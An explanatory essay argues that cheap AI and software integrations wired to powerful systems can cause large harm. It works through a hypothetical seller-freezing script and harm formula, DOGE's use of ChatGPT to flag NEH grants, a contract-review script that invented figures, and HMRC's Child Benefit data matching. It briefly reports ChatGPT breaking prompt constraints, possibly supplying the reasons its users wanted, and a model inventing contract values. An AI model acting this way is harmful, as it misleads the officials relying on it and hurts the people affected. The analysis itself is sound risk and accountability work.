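# How Trivially Simple AI Integrations Can Cause Catastrophic Harm

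## Simple integrations and the powers they connect to

Many organisations now let software act on an AI model's output, for example by stopping a payment, closing an account, sending a message or deleting a file. An integration is the code, prompt or setting that connects the model to the system that acts. One person can write a useful integration in an afternoon, but a mistake in it can still hurt thousands of people or destroy a company, because the system it connects to already had the power to do that. The problem is older than AI, and automatic rules and ordinary software updates have caused the same sort of damage without an AI model.

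### A ten-line script

In a hypothetical example, an online marketplace pays 20,000 sellers every Friday. A few of them are fraudsters who collect money and never ship anything, so an employee on the payments team keeps a spreadsheet with a row for each seller's orders, refunds, complaints, and support desk notes. The employee writes a ten-line script that sends each row to a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and asks whether the seller looks fraudulent, yes or no. If the reply is yes, the script instructs the marketplace's payment system to freeze that seller's payout.

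Both messages are API calls, meaning single requests from one program to another, such as "classify this text" or "freeze this payout". They look much alike in the script, at about a line each, but the call to the payment system leaves a person without that week's income, while the call to the model only returns a word.

A script like this is a thin wrapper, meaning an integration that does little more than pass data to an existing model and pass the answer on. The head of Consensus, which sells an AI search tool for research papers, wrote in Fortune (2024) that "a thin GPT wrapper" was the biggest insult anyone could aim at an AI start-up (GPT is OpenAI's family of models). PYMNTS's *Google Exec Warns AI Wrapper Startups Could Be in Trouble* uses "wrapper" for companies that put a product layer around somebody else's model. Drew Breunig, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025),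 recalled that small teams brought the first such products to market quickly. The commercial worry is that other teams can copy a product that a small team can build quickly. The same ease lets people quickly deploy an integration in places where nobody has thought about what it can affect.

The AI part costs next to nothing. If each row, with the question, comes to 300 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) and each reply to five, the whole list takes six million tokens in and 100,000 out. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* announcement gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens in and $0.50 per million out for a small model pitched for classification, among other jobs. At that price, the weekly bill would be 65 cents. In November 2026 Willison (2026) found the same price on small models from OpenAI and Meta, and a price 80 times higher on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest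 models on sale, which would bring the bill to $52. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer use more tokens, so real bills vary, but not by enough to strain a budget.

### Whose power the script uses

In this example, the expensive part was everything around the model. Other engineers spent years on the payment system, managers negotiated contracts with banks, and the 20,000 sellers signed up one at a time, perhaps over a decade. The employee did not have to repeat any of that work. The script needed only a credential, in this case a key, which is a long password that a program presents to show that it may use an API. With the key, the ten lines can do whatever the key permits.

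A system's authority is what it is able and permitted to do without anyone else agreeing. It is easy to miss, because someone could read a ten-line script closely, find no bug, and still not know how much the script can do.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an old example that involves no AI. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) whose users could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The operators also wanted the compiler to record statistics in its own directory, so they gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy argues that the code for writing the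 notes was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence, even though nobody had changed the code.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies much the same reasoning to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. How far one mistake can spread depends on the agent's passwords and keys, its file permissions, its network routes, and the other services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt changes none of these. A list of the agent's tools doesn't show everything it can do, since an agent without permission to delete a backup may still be able to fetch an administrator's key that allows it. Some platforms also offer only coarse permissions. If the marketplace's payment system is one of them, the key that freezes payouts may also close accounts and change bank details, and the script gets those powers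 whether or not its author considered them.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that an AI agent's unused permissions should count as exposure, because an attack is when they would come into use. Bank regulators treat undrawn credit lines similarly, counting part of the line as exposure even though the customer has borrowed nothing yet.

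Reach is the number of people, accounts or machines a system can affect before someone stops it. The script can reach at most 20,000 sellers, and fewer if somebody notices in time. Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at whose cost someone can undo a wrong action. It matters who bears the cost, because the marketplace can release a frozen payout with a click and clear the error from its own books, while a seller who missed the rent that Friday still owes the late fee.

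### A rough formula

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would not get back, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee carry this over to AI agents: the chance of a harmful action, times its severity after whatever people can recover, times the exposure that the action can reach. For a system that makes one small decision many times over, a plainer version will do:

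harm ≈ N × w × h × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of actions the system takes before someone stops it, w is the share of those actions that are wrong, h is the harm of each wrong action, and r is the part of that harm that people later undo.

Suppose 200 of the marketplace's 20,000 sellers are fraudsters, and the model gives the right answer on 90% of the fraudsters and 95% of the honest sellers. It then flags 180 fraudsters and 990 honest sellers, so N is 1,170 and w is about 85%. There are 99 honest sellers for every fraudster, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose also that a wrong freeze does $400 of harm: $300 in delayed payouts that the marketplace eventually releases, and $100 in late fees and lost sales that nobody repays. That makes r 75%. The remaining harm is 990 times $100, or $99,000, and the model costs 65 cents to run.

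Small changes to the integration greatly change the harm. If the script writes "yes" in a new column of the spreadsheet without touching the payment system, nobody loses anything until a person acts on the column. If the script stops after 20 freezes and waits for someone to look, it harms about 17 honest sellers, by $1,700 in total. That cap might take two more lines of code. On a marketplace with two million sellers and the same proportion of fraudsters, the identical script would do $9.9 million of harm, and the model would cost $65 to run.

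The formula has no term for lines of code or for the computing power used to train the model, though both can affect the result through w. If the employee paid the $52 for the stronger model, and that model were right about 99% of honest sellers, 198 of them would lose a payout and the harm would fall to $19,800. The two-line cap reduces the harm by much more.

N depends heavily on speed. At ten rows a second, the script finishes the whole list in 33 minutes. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) explains how Google plans for outages, with no AI involved. The three factors Google can reduce roughly match the formula: how often something fails, how much of the service it takes down, and how long recovery takes. In the paper's worked example, a service that aims to be up 99.99% of the time has about 17 minutes to deal with a typical outage: two for the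 alarm, five for an engineer to start investigating, and ten for the repair. The marketplace script would get through 4,200 sellers before the engineer started work and 10,200 by the end of the repair. This assumes there is an alarm for too many frozen payouts, which seems unlikely for a script one employee wrote on a spreadsheet.

The formula is crude, and filling it in with averages will usually understate the harm, because the terms get worse together. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the script freezes ten payouts and gets one wrong, and on the tenth day a faulty export shifts the spreadsheet's columns, so that it freezes 1,000 and gets 900 wrong. The average number of freezes is 109 a day and the average wrong share is 18%, which multiply to about 20 wrong freezes a day. The true average is 91. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", after a similar problem in finance. They simulated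 a customer-service agent in which an attacker who gets in makes harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in scope, all at once. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks hit only 3% of the sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact ratios mean little, but any fault that worsens several terms at once will also make the estimate too low.

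Nagaraj and Lee also object to reducing harm to a single number. There is no agreed way to weigh a leaked medical record against a lost dollar, so any constant that converts one into the other hides a value judgement. They add that setting money aside beforehand does not help with irreversible harm, and that the remaining option is to make the action impossible in advance. The formula is therefore good for ranking systems and seeing which term to work on, but rather bad for measuring suffering.

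### The claim under test

Safety attention means testing, review, monitoring and legal duties. There are reasons to expect it to follow engineering effort. A large project has a budget and a launch date and usually needs someone's approval, while an employee's script may need none. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If attention does follow effort, low-effort deployments with large consequences will not receive it, since effort does not appear in the formula. This claim is worth testing against real cases.

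The argument could fail in several ways. One is that small jobs may already get plenty of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence for this from a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took using the company's models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some form of human involvement, against 67% on the most complex. Across the whole sample, 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But 0.8% of that sample is still around 8,000 actions, and Anthropic cautions that the averages can hide risky deployments. The figures also depend on a model's classification of each call, made with little information about the customer's wider system. And simple tasks are different from simple integrations. Freezing a payout,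 for example, is about as simple as a task can be, whatever integration performs it.

Selection bias is another worry, because people write up disasters and not the many thin wrappers that sort email without incident. A collection of disasters can show that small integrations can cause large harm, and how, but not how often.

The hardest objection, to my mind the one to keep in view, is that none of this may be about AI.

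The security foundation OWASP lists the main risks in applications built on language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* entry attributes damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, regardless of what made the model go wrong. On that reading, the marketplace's mistake was to hand out a powerful key carelessly, and the remedy is to limit access, as security engineers have advised for decades. The claim can survive this in a narrower form, that attention should go to what a system can do, and that effort and computing power are poor indicators of which systems need it.

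The comparison includes two failures of ordinary software, Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 and the CrowdStrike update of 2024. If small changes to such software did great damage through powers that already existed, then the damage does not depend on a language model being present. These cases provide no evidence about how often language models give wrong answers, or how many more people will write such scripts now that having a model judge 20,000 sellers costs 65 cents.

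People use "catastrophic" for two levels of harm. It can mean ruin for the people or organisation hit, such as a seller who loses the shop over a missed payout or a firm that loses the only copy of its data. It can also mean mass harm on a national or global scale, such as hospitals, banks and airlines all stopping on the same day. The marketplace script could be catastrophic for some of its 990 honest sellers, but the harm would be far from national in scale. Evidence that simple integrations ruin individuals and companies does not by itself show that they can cause mass harm, which would take either a system with enormous reach or the same fault in a great many places at once.

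## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants, 2025

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the United States agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, two officials from outside the agency cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Shortly before, one of them had given ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants with a single standard question. At the small-model price in the marketplace example, the run would cost about five cents. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and in May 2026 Judge McMahon held in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the mass cancellation was unconstitutional and that the officials had no legal power to carry it out.

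### From ratings to cancellation letters

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end programmes and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning policies meant to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. A second order that day did the same for "gender ideology". NEH staff, without using AI, rated each award made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for its connection to these subjects. Their ratings did not by themselves end any grant.

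The two outsiders, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that Trump had created to cut federal spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project. Before they met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions on his own, again without AI, for words such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. He noted that the roughly $322 million not yet paid out could "presumably be clawed back".

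Fox and Cavanaugh received the staff ratings the next day. Fox marked as DEI every grant the staff had rated high, medium or low, and put the rest, which were rated N/A, to ChatGPT. There were 1,162 of these, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox gave ChatGPT only the short project description from a spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not open the applications or look at project websites themselves.

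Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into one list. A column headed "DEI Rationale" held either a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's sentence, word for word. McDonald received the list without learning where the sentences came from. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and that a grant should continue wherever the rationale itself made clear that the project had no DEI component. He conceded in the email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

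They also reviewed about 400 grants from the Biden years that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed them wasteful unless they suited the new administration. About 40 grants survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

Fox worked on the letters with a DOGE lawyer, signed them with McDonald's name, and sent them from a Microsoft email account outside the agency's mail system. Most went out on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting. The agency's chief information officer later apologised to one group of grantees and told them that staff like him had not realised it was happening.

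The NEH's ordinary process is slow by comparison. An application goes to a panel of expert reviewers, then to staff, then to a council of private citizens, and finally to the chair. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled, the grantees had broken the terms of their grants.

### One question for every grant

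Fox's prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. He also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", according to the full prompt, which the American Council of Learned Societies published with its list of court exhibits. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

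The question put to ChatGPT was much looser than the order behind it. Trump's order told agencies to list grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" DEI, and the NEH's staff had rated how far each grant promoted it. Most studies of human beings probably relate to diversity without advancing any policy, and the words "at all" encouraged ChatGPT to count even the faintest link. The reply format made this worse, because a language model writes its answer in order and, unless it works through the problem beforehand, commits to "Yes" or "No" before composing an explanation that fits.

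ChatGPT's explanations were often poor. A whaling museum had applied for money to plan a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton, and its description said visitors would have an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT answered that this was "aligned with DEI principles". It also flagged a plan to publish every surviving inscribed law from classical Rome, explaining that the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", which is a fair summary of the project but doesn't connect it to DEI.

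A third grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT restated the topic and added "#DEI" at the end. The reply broke two of Fox's instructions because it was about 180 characters long and contained the words "This description". Anyone who compared the column of replies with the prompt could have seen that something was wrong.

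These answers would look wrong under almost any definition, but many others would not look wrong to Fox. ChatGPT flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, the worst episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Under questioning, Fox defended the label, saying that the film concerned a single race. He said his own test was whether a project focused on any ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Taken literally, that test would also cover the grants on Victorian poets and an Italian composer that DOGE kept. Fox's prompt did not include whatever standard was actually applied.

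McMahon suggested another cause. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Chatbots are known to try to please users, but the prompt did not mention cancellation, and its words "at all" could produce most of these answers without any guess about what the user wanted. ChatGPT also seems to have answered "No" several hundred times, which it would be unlikely to do if it were only trying to please the officials.

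### What a "Yes" was worth

Fortune (2026) overstated how often ChatGPT answered "Yes" when it reported that 1,057 of the 1,163 grants analysed with ChatGPT, or 91%, came back flagged. The 1,057 is the number of grants marked DEI on Fox's merged list, which included the ones that the NEH's own staff had flagged. About 400 grants were flagged by neither ChatGPT nor the staff. If ChatGPT saw all of those, it answered "Yes" to roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants, or about two thirds. If it saw only some, its share of "Yes" answers was higher.

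Either figure is bad for a filter, because a filter is useful to the extent that it leaves things out. Suppose 100 of the 1,162 grants advanced DEI by a definition everybody accepted. An official who picked grants at random would be right 8.6% of the time. If ChatGPT flagged 760 grants, including all 100, its precision (the share of flagged grants that it was right to flag) would be 13%, with 660 false positives. At 1,057 flags, its precision would fall to 9.5%, barely better than picking at random.

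The general rule is that if a filter flags a share f of all cases, then

precision ≤ (share of true cases overall) ÷ f

With f at 91%, a flag can multiply the chance of being right by at most 1.1, and with f at two thirds, by at most 1.5. These limits hold however good the model is, and they are lower if the filter misses anything.

So Fox could learn very little from a "Yes", but he could have learned more from a "No". If a question this loose turns up no connection to DEI, the project very likely has none. A careful official might have used the "No" answers to clear several hundred grants and then read the rest properly. DOGE cancelled most of the grants that got a "No" as well.

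The precision of the actual run can't be calculated, because nobody had defined a correct answer. The marketplace employee is better off, since they can at least find out later which sellers were fraudsters. Someone could have tested the prompt in an afternoon by writing down a definition of DEI, having a person apply it to perhaps 50 descriptions, and comparing the results with ChatGPT's. This would probably have exposed the problem before any letter went out.

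Fox's keyword search could only show that a word occurred in a grant's description. ChatGPT wrote a sentence for each grant, and in a column headed "DEI Rationale" those sentences looked like somebody's judgement. McDonald treated them as judgements in his email, arguing that some of them failed to support cancellation.

### How much the AI caused

ChatGPT appears to have played a smaller role in the cancellation of 1,400 grants than some accounts suggest. The staff had flagged roughly 300 of the grants on the merged list before ChatGPT was involved, and their criteria were also loose. They rated one grant "medium" for DEI because the book it funded "discusses white supremacy and Black women's experience of discrimination". DOGE also cancelled about 360 of the roughly 400 grants that had no flag.

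Those unflagged grants allow a crude estimate of the effect of a "Yes". Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a flag meant certain cancellation. Unflagged grants still had about a 90% chance of being cancelled. If the 760 or so grants that ChatGPT flagged had survived at the same rate as the unflagged ones, about 76 more would have been spared, or 5% of the total cancelled. The true figure could well be lower, since DOGE mostly spared grants for the papers of famous men, which ChatGPT may not have flagged anyway.

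The officials probably did not need ChatGPT's rationales, since they also overrode McDonald about grants that had none. There is still a case that ChatGPT had a larger effect. McDonald was resisting because his staff had found nothing wrong with the N/A grants, and ChatGPT gave Fox a written reason for each of hundreds of them within days. Writing them by hand would have taken weeks, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not want to take that long. (Cavanaugh said that DOGE moved fast to stop employees "dragging their feet".) Without ChatGPT, the plan might have stalled or shrunk.

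McMahon wrote that the 1,057 grants on the merged list ended because of their perceived link to DEI "and that basis alone". That finding concerns the reason DOGE acted on. Most of these grants could have been cancelled anyway for another reason, because the officials had arrived wanting what McDonald called a "clean slate". In terms of the harm formula, ChatGPT had little influence on how many grants DOGE cancelled. The number was large mostly because of a decision to target four years of awards at once.

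In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a second DOGE script, written by Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The script sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each of the department's contracts to a language model, which judged whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. It also got basic facts wrong, putting the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

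That script is arguably worse than Fox's prompt, because it invented numbers. Yet of the contracts it marked, ProPublica could identify only about two dozen, or around 1%, that the department had cancelled by then. The real number may have been higher, because the department published few details. Lavingia told the reporters that he would not advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. At the NEH, every grant that ChatGPT flagged was cancelled.

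### Who answers for ChatGPT's answers

The government argued in court that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context in the grant descriptions, so any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected the argument. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and wrote, in a line quoted by the Miami Herald, that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox had described those answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a single grant he had spared after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. McMahon observed that lawyers punished for filing case citations invented by AI could have offered the same excuse.

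The court gave three grounds for its judgment. DOGE had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the viewpoints it saw in them and for their association with the previous administration. It had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. It also had no authority from Congress, which gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair.

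The last ground would stand even if a person had written every rationale by hand. Fox was not permitted to cancel the grants, but he was able to because he had a mailing list, administrator access to an email account and an acting chairman who would lend his name. Nothing in the process checked whether he had permission until a judge did. A marketplace can at least limit what a software key allows, but no such setting existed here.

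ChatGPT did affect the equal protection ruling, in the plaintiffs' favor. Officials who discriminate rarely write their reasons down, but Fox's prompt asked for a reason every time. McMahon found hundreds of rows in which the stated reason was simply that a project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, calls this kind of "smoking gun" extremely rare in constitutional litigation. The plaintiffs had to fight to get this evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete file on the decision, none of which mentioned generative AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more.

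Ascher, a lawyer who writes on government use of AI, argues that a language model is a tool and that an agency goes wrong when it treats one as a source of authority. He would have agencies use models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. (He also writes that DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants on the basis of ChatGPT's answers, but that figure is too high, given the 300 that staff had flagged and the 400 with no flag.) His test is sensible, but the NEH case would have met its practical requirement that officials be able to review the output. At a minute each, one person could have read all 1,162 answers in about 19 hours. The officials did not review them, so a rule that only requires review to be possible would have missed the problem.

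### What the ruling could restore

McMahon had already suspended the cancellations in 2025 and barred the government from spending the money on anything else while the case went on. Her final ruling declared the cancellations "without legal effect", as quoted by the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs. According to the law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), the agency must reinstate the grants and may not reallocate the funds.

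*A Federal Judge Ruled the NEH Grant Terminations Unconstitutional* (Cummings, 2026) reported on 20 May, about two weeks after the judgment, that the reinstated grants had not been paid. Part of the reason may be how American courts divide their work. A federal district judge can set aside an unlawful decision, but claims for more than $10,000 owed under a contract with the government generally go to a separate Court of Federal Claims. McMahon acknowledged that an order that amounted to enforcing payment might require a second lawsuit there, so grantees could win their case before her and still not be paid.

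The cancellations could be severe for individual grantees, though they were nowhere near a national catastrophe. Many NEH grants require the holder to give up other work. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian at Lehman College in New York, says the terms of his $60,000 award barred him from teaching, so he had no other income when the cancellation letter came. Lee Jasperse, who teaches at the University of Chicago, lost a $30,000 fellowship because it depended on NEH money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers, had taken leave from her teaching job for a grant that DOGE ended after three months.

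Courts cannot undo some of the harm. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, won a $60,000 NEH grant to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. She says the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. The grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, but DOGE cancelled it four weeks before it began. McMahon's ruling came a week after the grant period would have ended.

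## Benefits stopped and debts raised by data matching in Britain and Australia

In the autumn of 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families because airline records suggested they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to the money. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, largely by averaging their yearly earnings over 26 fortnights.

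Both schemes compared two sets of official records under a fixed rule, without machine learning, so the same records always gave the same answer. Unlike the vague chatbot question that produced bad flags at the NEH, these rules were precise, and much of the harm came from what officials did after a case was flagged.

### Flights out and no flights back

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026–27. A claimant normally has to live in the UK. HMRC checks this when a claim starts, but then relies on parents to report a move, and it may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. HMRC estimated that fraud and error caused overpayments of £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit. Unreported moves abroad were among the main causes.

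The Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, receives passengers' details from airlines before they travel. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC came to use these details. The two departments began talking in 2021 and settled on a law that allowed the sharing in 2023. HMRC would send claimants' names and dates of birth, and the Home Office would send back the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

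Both departments knew the match had gaps. The data included people who had booked flights but never boarded. It did not cover ferries or trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by sea looked as if it had never returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the records could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

HMRC tried the match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024 and got back 4,262 names. It removed 79 for reasons such as a death or a claim that had already ended. It removed another 527 because its Pay As You Earn records, which show the wages employers report for tax, suggested that the person still had a job in Britain. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. It eventually judged 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible.

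The travel match was a far better filter than the ChatGPT prompt at the NEH. ChatGPT flagged around two thirds of the grants it was given, while the travel match flagged 2% of the sample, and more than half of the people it flagged had no right to the benefit. HMRC's other Child Benefit checks had a success rate of about 50%, and HMRC used the travel match's higher rate to justify suspending payments before making enquiries. But 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those suspended, temporarily lost their payments. HMRC understood that a wider rollout would catch eligible people too, but estimated that they would make up under 1% of recipients and face a "small additional administrational burden".

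### What changed before the rollout

HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025, opening a few hundred enquiries a week, and scaled up from mid-September. By then the scheme differed from the pilot in three ways.

HMRC had moved the employment check from the start of an enquiry to the end, after payments had been suspended. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff from another benefit, but they were not free in time, so it used temporary workers. Reading pay records takes some judgement because a pension or a job with an international employer can look like work in Britain, and HMRC thought the task too hard for temporary workers to do upfront. In evidence published in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, described the move as a way to "streamline the process at an operational level". The committee's chair, Meg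 Hillier, told him she was puzzled about what the advantage had been.

The Home Office also searched the previous five years of travel, instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot. This was unplanned, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started, partly because the share of records that matched had stayed about the same. A longer window brings in people whose time abroad ended years ago, and HMRC wrote to some parents about absences from before the child in question was born. The steady match rate is some reason to doubt that the longer window caused most of the harm.

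HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to claimants who had flown to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and a six-page letter to other claimants. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to confirm claims under the Withdrawal Agreement, the Brexit treaty that lets some people living in Europe keep the benefit. But it sent the long version to everyone whose flight went to Europe, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. HMRC believes most of the people it wrote to got this version.

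HMRC asked for proof such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Some parents had no return ticket because they had not travelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Asking for this much proof did not affect whom HMRC flagged, but it made a wrong suspension harder to end. HMRC also terminated the benefit of people who did not reply, so it may have recorded some eligible parents as ineligible.

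Northern Ireland had the worst error rate. A family from Belfast can fly out of a local airport, return through Dublin and drive across the open border, so the Home Office has a record of the departure but not the return. Marks (2026) reported in a letter to the Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish families in the rollout (90%) were entitled to the benefit, against roughly 60% elsewhere. The pilot was too small to show the pattern. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that probably only about 140 of its cases came from Northern Ireland. HMRC could have found the problem without a pilot, because the gap in the records for these routes was already on file and travellers could have explained it.

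### Who agreed to it

At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff decided to move the employment check and lengthen the letter. HMRC said the staff had felt empowered to make such decisions at a working level. It had not named a senior official as the scheme's owner, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

A cross-government board examined the scheme's business case before the pilot and backed the wider rollout in the summer of 2025. Its job was to judge whether the data sharing was necessary, lawful and secure, and HMRC regarded its later use of the matches as outside the board's remit. The board therefore based its approval on pilot results from a version of the scheme that HMRC had already decided to change. It has since said it would expect to hear about such major changes.

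This fits the suspicion that changes get more scrutiny when they take more effort. The data sharing took years to negotiate and had a pilot, a business case and a board. Moving the check changed who would lose their income, but it took only one workshop and nobody outside the team reviewed it.

HMRC told the auditors that it made no automated decisions and that staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand. That may well be true, but without the employment check staff had little evidence beyond the travel record, and they opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October. HMRC realised in about mid-October that something was wrong, as calls rose and journalists and MPs began asking questions, but it didn't stop opening cases until the end of the month. Had it stopped on Sunday 19 October, it would have suspended payments to about 5,600 fewer families.

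### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by looking at every match that HMRC investigated, including the ones that pay records cleared.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by pay records | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
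| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Matches that were either eligible or cleared by pay records (the two middle rows) made up 46% of the pilot's total and 59% of the rollout's. The missing employment check explains only part of the difference. If, before suspending anyone, HMRC had run the check that it brought back that autumn, 5,327 families would have kept their payments, and about 49% of the remaining suspensions would have been correct, compared with 38%. That would have recovered only about half of the fall from the pilot's 61%.

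Even this probably overstates how well the check works. The version HMRC brought back was simpler than the original and more favourable to claimants. The original had removed only 12% of the names that the Home Office sent back in the pilot. At that rate it would have spared roughly 3,000 of the 14,000 or so families. The check also doesn't help self-employed people, who don't appear in payroll records.

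HMRC attributes the lower success rate to its decision, once the complaints started, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If so, some of the 59% were not entitled, and there were fewer wrongful suspensions than the figures suggest. The figures also contain errors in the other direction, because HMRC judged many people ineligible who had never answered. The Detail reports that HMRC reversed around 14% of such findings in the pilot on appeal.

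Most of the harm would have occurred even if the rollout had matched the pilot's accuracy at the planned scale. HMRC had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year. At the pilot's success rate, that would have meant suspending benefits for about 33,000 families, some 13,000 of them eligible. The actual rollout wrongly suspended benefits for about 14,400 families out of a smaller total, so it was clearly less accurate than the pilot.

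Members of Parliament had earlier heard higher numbers. A Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, counted 14,994 eligible families at the end of November, 63% of those suspended. In January Marks told the Treasury Committee the figure was 17,048, or 71%. The count then fell to 13,700 in March and stood at 14,400 in July. It should only have risen as more people replied, since thousands of cases were still open at both earlier dates. HMRC had miscounted, and Marks now puts the December figure at 12,800. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower number, "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning, apparently leaving out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared using pay records.

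### What HMRC gained and what families lost

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, before subtracting the cost of repairing the scheme and answering more than 22,500 calls. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, or several years of benefit, so the figure presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have gone on making. Still, the savings are large, and HMRC has a fair argument that the alternatives are worse. It could ask all 6.9 million families to prove periodically that they still live in Britain, which would take far more of parents' time, or it could let the overpayments continue. The auditors recommended that HMRC keep trying new methods and manage the risks better.

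HMRC backdated the payments of families it found eligible, so the suspensions were almost fully reversible in money terms, but reversing them was slow. At the end of October, around 11,900 of the families HMRC would eventually clear were still waiting, and around 1,600 still were at the end of December. A family with two children goes without about £45 a week during a suspension, or £360 over eight weeks. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long the average family waited.

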